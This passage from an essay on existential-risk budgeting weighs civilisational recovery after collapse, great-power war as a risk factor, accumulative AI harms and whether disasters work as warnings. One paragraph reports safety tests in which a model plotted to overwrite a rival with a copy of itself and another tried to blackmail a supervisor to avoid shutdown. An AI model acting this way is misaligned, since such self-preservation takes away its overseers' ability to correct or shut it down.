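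Rodriguez uses these times to estimate the chance that the survivors' descendants would regain industry before an asteroid, a supervolcano or some other natural disaster wiped them out. From the long history of the genus *Homo*, she takes a natural extinction risk of at most 1 in 870,000 per year, which gives a 97 to 99.99% chance of recovery. Our own species has existed for a much shorter time, so its history rules out with near certainty only risks above 1 in 14,000 per year. At that rate, people who needed 33,000 years to recover would have about a 9% chance of lasting long enough. The true rate is probably far lower, but the chance of a slow recovery depends heavily on it.

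A bigger problem is that the calculation gives industrialisation some chance of happening in every period, so it is bound to happen eventually if people survive. Because this rules out permanent stagnation, the 97 to 99.99% estimate is little evidence about how likely stagnation is. Rodriguez does discuss one way people could get stuck. Farmers who grow just enough to live on cannot risk part of a harvest on a new method, and a small population produces few new methods to try. She thinks books and abandoned machines would help them escape, because they could copy methods they knew had worked. The model also leaves out wars and other man-made catastrophes during the recovery.

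### Climate change and the later warning

By 2022, Rodriguez thought stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had when she wrote the draft, mainly because extreme climate change could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. She did not write up most of her other reasons.

More recent climate estimates weaken the main one. *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a supplement to MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, reports that current policies once seemed likely to cause 4°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, but that the most likely figure is now about 2.7°C, with around a 5% chance of 4°C. The chance of 6°C has fallen from more than 10% to well below 1%.

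Experts disagree about how dangerous extreme warming would be. MacAskill, quoted in Schliesser's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), says that 7 to 10°C of warming would do enormous harm to tropical countries, but that it is hard to see how it would lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. In the 80,000 Hours collection, the environmental writer Mark Lynas puts the chance of collapse at 30 to 40% with 3°C of warming and 90% with 5°C, mainly because harvests might fail in several major farming regions at once. He gave these figures on the spot when an interviewer pressed him. Luke Kemp, who studies how societies collapse, and his colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had left the worst climate outcomes dangerously unexplored.

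People rebuilding after a collapse, however, would only need to be able to farm somewhere, since a small population needs much less good land than eight billion people. Even Lynas thinks that crops would still grow in Alaska or on the Antarctic Peninsula at 6°C. Rodriguez's warning is a good reason to distrust figures as high as 99.99%, but the climate evidence alone does not make permanent stagnation likely.

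### Rebuilding without easy coal

Early industry got both heat and power from coal that people could dig out near the surface, and we have burned a lot of it. In an essay quoted by the Long Now Foundation, Dartnell explains that smelting metal, making glass and concrete, and producing artificial fertiliser all require very high temperatures. He says a society could "maybe" industrialise without fossil fuels, though it would be extremely difficult. He thinks its best chance would be to burn wood for heat and generate electricity from renewable sources.

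In that essay, Dartnell imagined a world with no accessible coal to explore a collapse one or two centuries from now, or one whose survivors lived too far from a mine. In the 80,000 Hours collection, he says that most of the easily reached oil is gone but plenty of coal remains, and that survivors could dig much of it from open pits. A risk budget for the next ten years covers collapses that would happen while much of this coal was still in the ground.

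MacAskill argues that we should stop burning fossil fuels soon, partly to leave some coal for survivors of a collapse. *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video summarising a chapter of his book, says that 80 million survivors would find it incredibly hard to industrialise without easy access to coal. It still concludes that humanity would probably recover from losing 99% of its people, though this might take centuries.

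Charcoal could replace coal for some purposes, and Brazil already uses it to make part of its steel. Growing the wood takes a lot of land, but after a disaster that killed most people, forests would spread over abandoned farms within a decade or two. Dartnell warns that as the population grew, farms and forests would compete for land again, as they did in England by the reign of Elizabeth I.

Rodriguez's growth figures give an idea of how long survivors would have to find a source of heat other than wood. If 90% of people died and the population then grew by about 1% a year, it would return to its present size in roughly 240 years. At 2.2% a year, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, it would take about a century. Survivors who had not found another source of heat by then could run short of wood just as they needed more of it.

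Simple wind power would help, but not nearly enough to restore present living standards. In her draft on stagnation, Rodriguez mentions a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator. It produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The average European uses about 40,000 and the average American 90,000, so a society would need almost one such windmill per person to live as Europeans do now. Early industrial societies used far less energy, so the comparison is better evidence of how rich the survivors' descendants could become than of whether they could build factories.

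### What past disasters show

In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024), Riris and colleagues studied how well populations recovered from declines over 30,000 years of prehistory. The sample covered 16 locations around the world, according to *Historical data suggest hard knocks to human societies build long-term resilience* (2024). They used more than 40,000 radiocarbon dates to estimate population changes, since places where more people lived usually leave more remains to date.

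Riris and colleagues found that populations that suffered downturns more often became better at withstanding later ones and recovering from them. Farming and herding societies had more frequent declines but also tended to be more resilient. Recovery was slow, however. Bournemouth University (2024), where Riris works, reports that the typical disturbance lasted 98 years and that many lasted for centuries.

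The study measures population size, which is weak evidence of a society's technology or institutions. A village could return to its former size but still have lost half its crafts. The finding about frequent downturns may not apply to us, because industrial civilisation has never been through a global collapse and has had no chance to learn from one. The 16 places also did not all fail at the same time, so neighbours could trade with a struggling population or move in after it had gone.

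What We Owe the Future's *End Notes* gives a popular estimate that Genghis Khan's conquests killed more than 10% of the world's population, although the figures for both deaths and population are very uncertain. Ord points to the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europeans, but civilisation did not collapse, even within Europe. These cases suggest that losing a tenth or a third of the population need not cause a society to collapse. But most medieval Europeans grew their own food or lived near people who did, while a modern city would soon run out of food if lorries and power stations stopped.

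The Americas are a more troubling example. European diseases killed perhaps nine in ten of the indigenous people. The survivors avoided extinction, but colonists took most of the land, which kept them from rebuilding their own states. People who lose nearly everything are badly placed to resist anyone who comes through the disaster stronger, whether that is another country or, in an AI catastrophe, a small group that controls the remaining systems.

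Services can return quickly after a city is bombed. Rodriguez, in a discussion with Wiblin and Harris, gives the examples of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the atomic bombs killed about a third of the population and destroyed around 90% of the buildings. Trains were running again by about the second day, the water pumps worked within days, and the surviving homes had electricity after roughly a month. The speed astonished her, but she adds that the comparison with a global collapse is imperfect. It covers only two cities, and both could get food, engineers and spare parts from the rest of Japan.

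The same limitation applies to most fallen civilisations. Ord notes that when the western Roman Empire broke up, its eastern half carried on and China and the Americas were unaffected. Historians who study collapse often count each Egyptian dynasty as a separate civilisation, so he doubts that we can learn much about a global collapse from their figures for how long civilisations last. Ord does not think that trade and communication now connect the whole world quite as closely as they once connected a single empire. If they did, the historical record would be a better guide to how often a global collapse might happen, but a worse guide to how people would recover, because nobody outside would be left to help.

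### Whether a rebuilt civilisation would have prospects as good as ours

Even if industry returned, humanity's prospects might be permanently worse. In the GiveWell post, Beckstead compares humanity to a damaged sapling that might still become a redwood. A sapling that loses many of its branches can survive and grow new ones but never reach its full height. Someone who had never seen a redwood grow could easily mistake the new branches for a full recovery.

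Rodriguez's work provides some of the understanding that Beckstead's gardener lacks. We know that survivors would have seeds, books and places to farm, and that a small number of people would be enough for humanity to survive. But she deliberately excluded permanent dystopia from her study of extinction. A commenter who found the study reassuring said he had always worried more that a collapse might leave people stuck at a low level of technology, or that they might regain industry with worse values.

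Denkenberger is fairly optimistic about recovery, but in the 80,000 Hours collection he lists several ways it could go wrong. A disease might wipe out the grass family, which includes wheat, maize and rice. Almost every early civilisation depended on grasses, except in the Andes, where people relied on potatoes. The struggle to survive might also favour people less willing to trust strangers, which could make large institutions hard to rebuild. He does not know how likely this loss of trust is. Sociologists find that people mostly help one another after floods and earthquakes, which gives some reason to doubt it, although those people can usually expect help to arrive.

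Resource depletion could also do lasting damage. Rodriguez thinks enough resources remain to rebuild civilisation once, and perhaps a few times, but she is much less sure they would last through many collapses. If scarcity slowed the survivors' descendants, they would spend longer in the dangerous period Arepo describes.

Ord has met people who put the overall chance of recovery at 99.9% and others who put it at 10%, and he stays cautious because there is so little evidence. Some of them may be thinking of different disasters. Ord considers a world with no civilisation, like that of 15,000 years ago, and finds it very hard to see how even a nuclear war could cause one. Researchers at the Open Philanthropy Project have worried more about a fall to a pre-industrial level, which would be easier to reverse but also much more likely, so it could be the greater danger overall.

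All of this matters for the pandemic in the example budget only if the pandemic causes a collapse. The earlier conversion assumed a 10% chance that it would send the world back to a pre-industrial state. Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere even if half the population died, and the pandemic in case (b) kills 6%. The 10% estimate therefore looks high, unless fear of infection keeps essential workers at home for months. At 1%, the pandemic would take up about 0.03 points of the budget instead of 0.28. A failed AI takeover that disabled power grids on several continents could be more likely to cause a collapse, even if it killed far fewer people at first.

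## Whether a survivable disaster raises or lowers later existential risk

The figure of 0.03 points covers only the chance that the pandemic causes a collapse. Even without a collapse, the pandemic could leave countries poorer, more suspicious of one another and worse at handling the next danger, which would increase its severity weight. It could also frighten them into taking more care, which would reduce the weight.

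Ord calls anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe an existential risk factor. The EA Forum's entry *existential risk factor* calls anything that lowers that probability an existential security factor. In *#72*, a podcast interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord uses war between great powers as an example of a risk factor. He imagines pressing a button that guarantees no such war over the next century. The size of the risk factor is the amount by which total existential risk would then fall.

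In symbols, let *p* be the chance that the war happens, *R*<sub>1</sub> the existential risk if it does, and *R*<sub>0</sub> the existential risk if it doesn't. The total risk is *pR*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*)*R*<sub>0</sub>. Pressing the button leaves only *R*<sub>0</sub>, so the risk falls by

*p*(*R*<sub>1</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>).

Ord puts total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guesses that eliminating the threat of great-power war would remove a tenth of it. That is one in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is far more than he attributes to asteroids. He likes this measure because it puts risk factors and direct risks on the same scale. People who worry about human extinction tend to admire work on asteroids and overlook work on relations between the United States and China, although the work on US-China relations may address the larger problem.

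The contributions of different risk factors do not add up to the total, because they overlap. If the chance of war had already been removed, ending hostility between governments would reduce risk by less. Ord also warns that almost any good cause, including better education, could count as a security factor. People might then relabel the work they already wanted to do and neglect more specific dangers.

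### Great-power war as a worked example

Stephen Clare, who researched the subject at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, has divided this risk factor into pathways. He considers the United States, China, India and Russia, and estimates that before 2100 there is about a 35% chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers and about a 10% chance of a war that kills more people than the Second World War.

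Clare sorts the pathways into three groups. Tension could do harm without any fighting, by making it harder for governments to cooperate and by speeding up work on dangerous weapons. A war could destroy civilisation directly. Or the world could survive the war but end up under a bad victor or too weak to withstand another disaster.

Nearly all the risk in his model comes from weapons that nobody has invented yet. He estimates the steps separately for a century with a great-power war and for one without.

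| Step | Without a war | With a war |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents transformative new weapons | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Somebody uses them | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Their use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

Suppose the chance of invention is 60%, and the chances of the other two steps are 50% and 10% with a war and 15% and 5% without one. These figures all lie within Clare's ranges. The risk from new weapons is then 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 3% with a war and 0.60 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.45% without one. A war therefore adds 2.55 percentage points, and since the chance of war is 35%, it contributes about 0.9 percentage points to total existential risk.

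In total, Clare puts the chance that great-power war leads to existential disaster this century at between 1 and 2%. The other pathways add very little. If there is a war, he gives a totalitarian victor a 1% chance of taking over the world and, if it does, a 1% chance of making its rule permanent, or one in 10,000 overall. He gives about the same odds that a later disaster would kill the survivors. He thinks even a large nuclear exchange would have only about a 5% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter, roughly half Rodriguez's estimate.

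He does not consider these inputs robust, and expects research to change some of them by a factor of ten. Several of the academics he consulted disliked the model because it omits rogue states and feedback loops, such as new weapons making countries more afraid of one another. He left out the effects of tension without war because he was too unsure of them. Tension might even reduce some risks, by encouraging governments to develop defences or by keeping them from all adopting the same mistaken policy. His total is close to Ord's, but he knew Ord's figure, so the agreement only weakly supports his estimate.

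The severity weight of a war depends on how much existential risk rises if the war happens. Ord's measure already includes the chance of war, so finding that rise means dividing his measure by that chance. With Clare's 35% chance of a great-power war, Ord's 1.7 points imply that such a war would raise existential risk by about 4.8 points, from 15% to nearly 20%. Humanity's chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is about 83% on Ord's figures, so the war's weight would be 4.8 divided by 83, or about 0.06. This probably overstates the effect of an actual war, because Ord's estimate also includes harm from the threat of war alone.

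Suppose the pandemic in case (b) made such a war ten percentage points more likely (an invented figure), perhaps because governments blamed one another for the outbreak. Existential risk would rise by about 0.5 points, which adds roughly 0.006 to the pandemic's weight, about as much as the 1% chance of collapse adds. The pandemic's entry in the example budget would double from 0.03 to 0.06 points, still far below the 1 point for the takeover.

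### How a disaster could raise later risk

In the GiveWell post, Beckstead describes several ways a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people could leave the survivors in more danger. One is a long stall in scientific progress. Innovative science depends on skills that students absorb from experienced researchers, who work in a fairly small number of places. If a disaster hit those places hardest, research might stall for decades. But people can copy and spread existing weapons without new discoveries, so the danger from those weapons would remain.

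If such weapons carried a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year (an invented figure), a fifty-year stall would add almost 5% to the total. This assumes that progress would otherwise have ended the danger, for example through better vaccines. If progress would mainly have produced deadlier weapons, a stall could reduce the risk.

Another shock might also strike before the survivors had recovered. Ord is sceptical that a "double catastrophe" like this adds much risk, because both events have to happen. If two independent events each have a one in 100 chance, the chance of both is one in 10,000. Even if the first event raised the chance of the second to one in five, the chance of both would be only one in 500.

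Ord applies this to climate change. He puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at about one in 10,000 per century. If there were a one in 20 chance of extreme warming, and the warming made a natural pandemic ten times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe, this would add less than 0.005 percentage points to existential risk. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that few people had tried to construct stronger examples. He also said that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think climate change is much more dangerous than he does, largely because of such indirect effects.

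Crises tend to cluster. Colin Rust, a commenter on the GiveWell post, gives the First World War as an example. It contributed to the influenza pandemic and the Second World War, and it killed many scientists, including the physicist Henry Moseley. By some measures, world trade did not return to its pre-war level until the 1990s. The example shows that one disaster can make others much more likely. It is weaker evidence about existential risk, because even that chain of disasters did not come close to ending civilisation.

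A disaster could also bring back violence between states. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme. Beckstead fears that if a disaster reversed the long decline in war but technology continued to advance, a similar programme could be far more destructive.

He also thinks a disaster could affect who builds advanced AI, and that less capable scientists working for an authoritarian regime in a violent world would be much more likely to create a superintelligence with misaligned values. Rivalry between states could also encourage haste, since a government that expects an attack has less patience for safety tests.

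The effect on AI risk could matter most, because AI is the largest risk on Ord's list. He estimates a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future, which makes 10% overall. A disaster that raised this by a tenth would add one percentage point, over 200 times as much as the extreme warming adds through natural pandemics. Ord suggests that the ordinary strain of climate change on governments and international institutions might be enough to raise AI risk that much. He offers this only as a sketch, but it suggests that an assessor should worry less about another blow to weakened survivors than about how functioning governments will handle AI after a disaster.

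### Small harms that add up

Harms too small to count as catastrophes can also raise later existential risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economies, political institutions and public trust, until one more event causes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. She compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

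Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack national infrastructure. AI helps private laboratories make deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

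Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, and riots follow. Governments struggle to restore order because people have learned to distrust what they see and hear. Errors in AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Countries absorbed in their own crises cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Together, these problems do more damage than civilisation can repair, though none of them threatened it alone.

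Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, as when a Covid outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to expect it to be permanent, because survivors would still have the books, tools and farmland that make recovery plausible. The event that triggers the collapse in her scenario is also already large, since blackouts on three continents could themselves be a sub-existential catastrophe.

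Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that their complexity is a reason to monitor them, and proposes that oversight bodies in different sectors share data and watch for critical thresholds, much as financial regulators do. She does not specify where those thresholds lie, which limits how much the hypothesis can contribute to a numerical budget for now.

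Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more fundamental criticism that all the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario makes matters worse, as if societies would slide towards disaster without organising against it. Citizens in the scenario do resist surveillance, but this only leads governments to watch them more closely. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology, and that their responses can slow, redirect or reverse its spread.

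Jedlička still thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before any such system exists, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail because customers rush to withdraw their money. His criticism gives reason to think a smooth decline into collapse is less likely, but it does not show that public resistance would make the world safer overall.

The financial system is a more concrete example of accumulative risk. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes how decades of deregulation led banks to hold less cash in reserve. As long as the system as a whole had enough, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so early trouble did not lead to stricter rules. After the financial crisis, stress tests became an important tool for central banks to estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks governments need ways to measure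 how vulnerable other social systems are to AI.

A position paper, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), adds that harms from repeated everyday use attract less attention than a single, easily imagined catastrophe. These harms may also build up without any one event clearly breaking a safety requirement. A risk budget that lists separate disasters could therefore miss them.

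### Disasters as warnings

A disaster could also make people safer. In the GiveWell post, Beckstead reports the argument that survivors of a great catastrophe might treat it as a warning shot and prepare better for anything that could cause extinction. This idea is important in *AI Survival Stories*, in which the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne study how humanity might survive advanced AI. One of their four routes to survival is a "cultural plateau", in which humanity bans research into systems powerful enough to destroy it. They suggest using any AI accidents that happen to win support for such a ban.

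Beckstead's main reply is that people tend to learn narrow lessons from disasters. People still cite the 1918 influenza pandemic when arguing for better biosecurity, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. He considers hundreds of millions of deaths an extremely large loss to suffer for better preparation against a worse disaster of the same type.

Soeren Mindermann, another commenter, objected that the 1918 pandemic was not a failure of international coordination. He suggested that a disaster that did result from such a failure might teach countries to cooperate on other dangers too. Beckstead doubted this. He wrote that coordination failures probably helped cause many devastating wars, but those wars do not seem to have made countries much better at cooperating on climate change.

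Governments could easily draw a narrow lesson of this kind from the pandemic in case (b). They might restrict what AI systems can tell people about pathogens without restricting the research that could lead to a loss of control. A failed takeover, as in case (c), would be a more relevant warning about a successful one, since both involve AI systems acting against the people who run them.

Even a relevant warning might not slow a race to build powerful AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race and predicts that a warning alone would make little difference, because each competitor would still have the same reasons to hurry. To slow the race, the disaster would have to change what competitors stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to make them pay for the harm they cause. The warning would speed up the race if competitors held certain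 beliefs about how they compare with their rivals. The paper also cites Growiec and Prettner, who show how a greater existential threat can make people more impatient and so less willing to invest in reducing it.

These results depend on assumptions about how competitors reason, and a model of rational competitors may not capture how elected governments respond to public anger. But the results do imply that a warning has to do more than make people afraid if each of them still expects to do better by going ahead.

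A warning could also come too late for governments to act on it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI development as computer hardware spreads, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models. Nobody may know when this has happened, so he recommends that governments take fairly cheap steps now to keep their options open. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in a reply to their critics, likewise say that AI becomes harder to remove as an economy uses it more widely.

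Some accumulative risks may come without warning. Vredenburgh points out that a system can withstand outside shocks until it has weakened to its tipping point. Before then, each shock it survives could easily look like evidence of its strength.

The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions which events could serve as warning shots for different decision-makers and how a warning can lead to useful changes. It suggests historical case studies, which are probably the best evidence available.

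### How governments responded to past disasters

The Cuban Missile Crisis is an encouraging case. Kennedy and Khrushchev found it so hard to communicate, and the delays so dangerous, that they set up a direct link between their governments. The crisis had exposed a specific weakness that was cheap to fix, and both sides benefited from fixing it. It was also a near miss, so they learned this without a catastrophe.

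The world wars led to broader reforms with mixed results. Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War, but it did not prevent the Second. In 1945 they created the United Nations. No war on that scale has followed, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build thousands of nuclear weapons and new ways to deliver them, which left them much more able to destroy civilisation than before the war. Clare is unsure whether the long peace since then reflects a real fall in the risk of great wars or just how rare such wars are.

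Covid is the closest recent precedent for the pandemic in the example budget. In *The Precipice*, Ord expected a clear and present danger to unite humanity. *The Precipice Revisited* reports that this unity lasted only a few months before people divided along familiar national and political lines. Many biosecurity experts had predicted that a panic would bring in new money and that neglect would follow, and they had planned to protect the money as memories faded. According to Ord, the panic never came. Spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointingly weak in Britain and even weaker in the United States.

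Research that makes pathogens more dangerous also continued after Covid much as before. Ord finds this especially surprising because credible investigations are about evenly divided on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. He says the pandemic may have killed more than 25 million people. If that many deaths did not lead governments to restrict the type of research that may have caused them, it is hard to be confident that an AI-assisted pandemic would lead them to restrict AI.

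The one large improvement was in the speed of vaccine development. Experts had expected a Covid vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within a year. Faster vaccines should also help against engineered pandemics. However, they came from work on the immediate emergency, while preparation for later ones depended on governments acting after the pressure had eased.

In a smaller case, even a direct warning achieved little. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock, escaped from a British research facility through a badly maintained pipe. Wiblin and colleagues report that the laboratory regained its licence after repairs, and that another leak occurred two weeks later. They also describe a warning that backfired, when a treaty against biological weapons directly inspired Japan's programme to develop them. The reasoning was that if Western powers wanted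 to outlaw such weapons, they must be especially good to have.

The pandemic in case (b) would kill about 20 times as many people as Covid, and its link to AI might be much clearer than Covid's link to a laboratory, so governments might react more strongly. But these cases are not evidence that a larger disaster automatically produces a better response. Reform seems easiest when the cause is clear, the remedy is cheap and nobody powerful loses from it. Strict limits on advanced AI would be expensive, and some very powerful companies and states would lose from them.

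Attempts to stop other technologies are not very encouraging either. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that unrest over rapid automation could be the warning that leads to a ban on more capable AI. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they know of no good historical example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in an industry. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in nineteenth-century England. There are minor exceptions, such as New Jersey's rule against drivers pumping their own petrol. Unrest also tends to stay within one country, so a European ban might leave the United States and China further ahead.

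No AI accident has come close to the death toll of a sub-existential catastrophe, so there is no direct evidence of how governments would respond to one. Safety tests have produced milder warnings. Cappelen and colleagues cite experiments in which one advanced model plotted to overwrite a competitor with a copy of itself, and another tried to blackmail a supervisor to avoid a shutdown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of setting up controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warnings. If such tests could persuade governments, they would provide the benefit of a warning shot without the deaths.

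### Whether a setback buys time

A disaster might also delay dangerous technology. In the GiveWell post, Beckstead describes the possibility that a catastrophe sets back industry more than it sets back science and society. Civilisation might then be more mature by the time people created advanced AI, and better able to control it.

He doubts the extra years would achieve much. Preparing for a technology decades in advance is hard because nobody knows what work it will require. But the quality of the people and institutions in charge matters however the technology turns out, and a catastrophe could damage both.

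Mindermann answered that extra time could improve people and institutions. Someone who expects AI to arrive before society is ready might think that a great disaster offers the only path to a good outcome, because it could allow another few hundred years of social progress. He called the assumption behind this view debatable and the timescale fairly optimistic.

Rust's comments give the argument some historical support. The Black Death raised wages in Western Europe, weakened serfdom and encouraged labour-saving inventions, so a terrible disaster can lead to a better society. Beckstead replied that the plague came before the rapid progress of recent centuries and so could not have interrupted it, whereas a disaster today could.

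Beckstead also saw no reason to expect a disaster to slow technology more than social progress, since it could damage the foundations of both. The argument from delay depends on that difference, because if a catastrophe slows AI research and safety research equally, people reach the same dangerous point later but no better prepared.

Waiting also adds risk while other dangers remain. At the 0.1% yearly risk in the earlier example, a 20-year delay adds about 2 percentage points to existential risk. To offset this, the delay would have to cut the risk from AI from Ord's estimate of 10% to about 8%. The pandemic in case (b) might not cause such a delay, because it would leave chip factories and data centres standing. A failed takeover that wrecked infrastructure could set AI back much further.

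In 2015, Beckstead thought civilisation was on course to be reasonably well prepared for the worst dangers. He therefore saw more room for a disaster to make things worse than better, and was uneasy about "rocking the boat". Someone who thinks humanity is heading for catastrophe would see less room for a disaster to make things worse, and could reasonably disagree with him about its overall effect on later risk.

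### Why a useful warning does not excuse the disaster

Suppose the pandemic strikes early in the decade and shocks governments into halving the risk of an AI takeover, from 1% to 0.5%. This lowers the pandemic's severity weight by about 0.005. The chances of collapse and of war had together added about 0.011, so the weight falls to roughly 0.006 and the entry returns to 0.03 points.

If the pandemic served as a more effective warning, its weight could be negative. For example, if it led governments to halve Ord's 10% risk from AI over the whole century, its weight would be about −0.04. A 5% chance of the pandemic would then subtract 0.2 percentage points from the budget, and a company that raised the chance to 20% would appear to make the world safer.

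Nobody should accept that conclusion, even if the arithmetic is right. The severity weight measures only humanity's long-run prospects, so it leaves out the 500 million people the pandemic kills. The benefit would come from rules that governments adopted afterwards, and they could adopt the same rules without a pandemic. A fair assessment would compare the disaster with less harmful ways of reducing the risk, as well as with doing nothing.

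Vredenburgh raises a moral objection to relying on accidents. She imagines a regulator who believes that only an accident will win support for a ban on dangerous AI, and so deliberately under-enforces safety rules. If an accident follows, the regulator has used the victims merely as a means of protecting other people. The plan is also reckless, because it needs an accident severe enough to bring about a ban but not to threaten humanity's survival.

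Cappelen and colleagues reply that they propose only to make good use of accidents that happen anyway, and do not support causing or allowing them. That distinction is reasonable for campaigners and governments after a disaster, but a risk budget applies beforehand, when companies and regulators can still prevent the disaster.

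## Whether a survivable catastrophe could change the long-run future

The severity weights so far depend on how a disaster changes the chance of a good future, and they treat all good futures as equally good. But the survivors of the pandemic in case (b) could regain their wealth and technology, avoid every later existential catastrophe, and still end up with harsher governments or less concern for others than they would have had otherwise. If the difference lasted, it would be a trajectory change, meaning a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs.

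### Separating survival from quality

*Beyond Existential Risk* names the two parts of the formula that MacAskill and Assadi use to compare an action *x* with the baseline *b*. The action's existential impact is (*P<sub>x</sub>* − *P<sub>b</sub>*)*K<sub>b</sub>*, and its trajectory impact is *P<sub>x</sub>*(*K<sub>x</sub>* − *K<sub>b</sub>*). As before, *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it.

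In one example, a world government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. It would be worth having only if it made the future less than 1% worse.

The formula also works for a disaster if *x* stands for a world in which the pandemic happens and *b* for one in which it doesn't. Suppose the pandemic left existential risk unchanged but made the surviving futures 1% worse on average. It would destroy 1% of the future's expected value, which would add 0.01 to the pandemic's severity weight. The chances of collapse and of war had together added about 0.011, so this would nearly double the weight and add 0.05 points to the pandemic's entry in the example budget. To equal the takeover through this effect alone, the pandemic would have to make surviving futures about 20% worse on average.

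### Whether the future can be partly spoiled

The future can hardly lose 1% or 20% of its value if nearly all possible futures are either very good or almost worthless. MacAskill and Assadi call this premise Dichotomy, and by their definition it must hold whatever people do. If an action could lead to a future of intermediate value, a large enough disaster presumably could too.

One defence of Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation will eventually converge on good values. MacAskill and Assadi consider a world controlled by a single immortal dictator. The dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments altogether for fear of being persuaded.

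A subtler argument for convergence is that people usually gain less and less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, while the good an extra dollar can do for others shrinks much more slowly. Someone who owned a galaxy would soon run out of personal wants, so they might spend nearly all their wealth on doing good even if their desire to do so was weak. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires never run out. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect as many star systems as they can. An individual's wish to be the richest person alive has a limit, but a society full of people with that wish will always want more. The argument also shows only that people would spend their money on what they believed was good, and they could be wrong.

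The defence of Maxipok based on an upper limit to value works only if the limit falls within a narrow range. If the present world were already close to the limit, humanity would have little to gain from surviving, and if the limit were very high, many surviving futures would fall well short of it. MacAskill and Assadi's main objection is that suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit. Making a future full of agony ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse. Bad futures would then differ enormously in value instead of clustering near zero. There are roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach, so even a minute chance that somebody fills them with suffering could outweigh the limited good of a happy future. Human survival would then be bad in expectation, a conclusion defenders of Maxipok would want to avoid.

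The remaining defence is that the best uses of resources are vastly better than nearly all the others. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best use "valorium". They argue that it should be compared with what future people are likely to do, not with every possible arrangement of matter. Nearly all possible arrangements are worthless, but people don't arrange matter at random. General Motors makes working cars, for example, even though almost no arrangement of matter is a working car.

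The psychological evidence on how good experiences can get is mixed. Sensations such as brightness and weight tend to grow with the logarithm of the stimulus, so a huge increase in the stimulus feels like a modest one. If pleasure works the same way, extremely good experiences may be rarer than some novelists' accounts suggest. MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best experience possible, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten good years must think the best possible experience is less than about a thousand times better than their own best moments. But evolution didn't select for maximum happiness, and future minds might be capable of much greater joy, so we can't settle the question from our own experience.

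Even if valorium exists, the future could be partly good if different groups divided up space. The division might last, because the distances between stars could make a star system much easier to defend than to attack. This may be the most relevant of MacAskill and Assadi's answers for a risk budget, since wars and pandemics can change which groups are powerful. A disaster shortly before the division could change the groups' shares without making anything else about the future worse.

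Their other general answer is that nobody knows which of these theories is right. Suppose you think Dichotomy has a 70% chance of being true, and that a disaster would make surviving futures 1% worse if Dichotomy is false. Your expected loss is then about 0.3%, at least if both possibilities have similar stakes. A severity weight is an average of this kind, so you can't set its trajectory part to zero just because you think Dichotomy is probably true.

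The stakes may differ, however. If the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than ordinary ones, far more might depend on our choices than if they are only ten times better. One might then act mostly as if Dichotomy were true, even while doubting it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning would give even more influence to a theory on which the best uses are a hundred thousand times better, and more still to one on which they are ten billion times better, until our choices depended entirely on wildly improbable theories. Their objection is a good reason to distrust this reasoning, but it leaves open how to compare stakes between moral theories.

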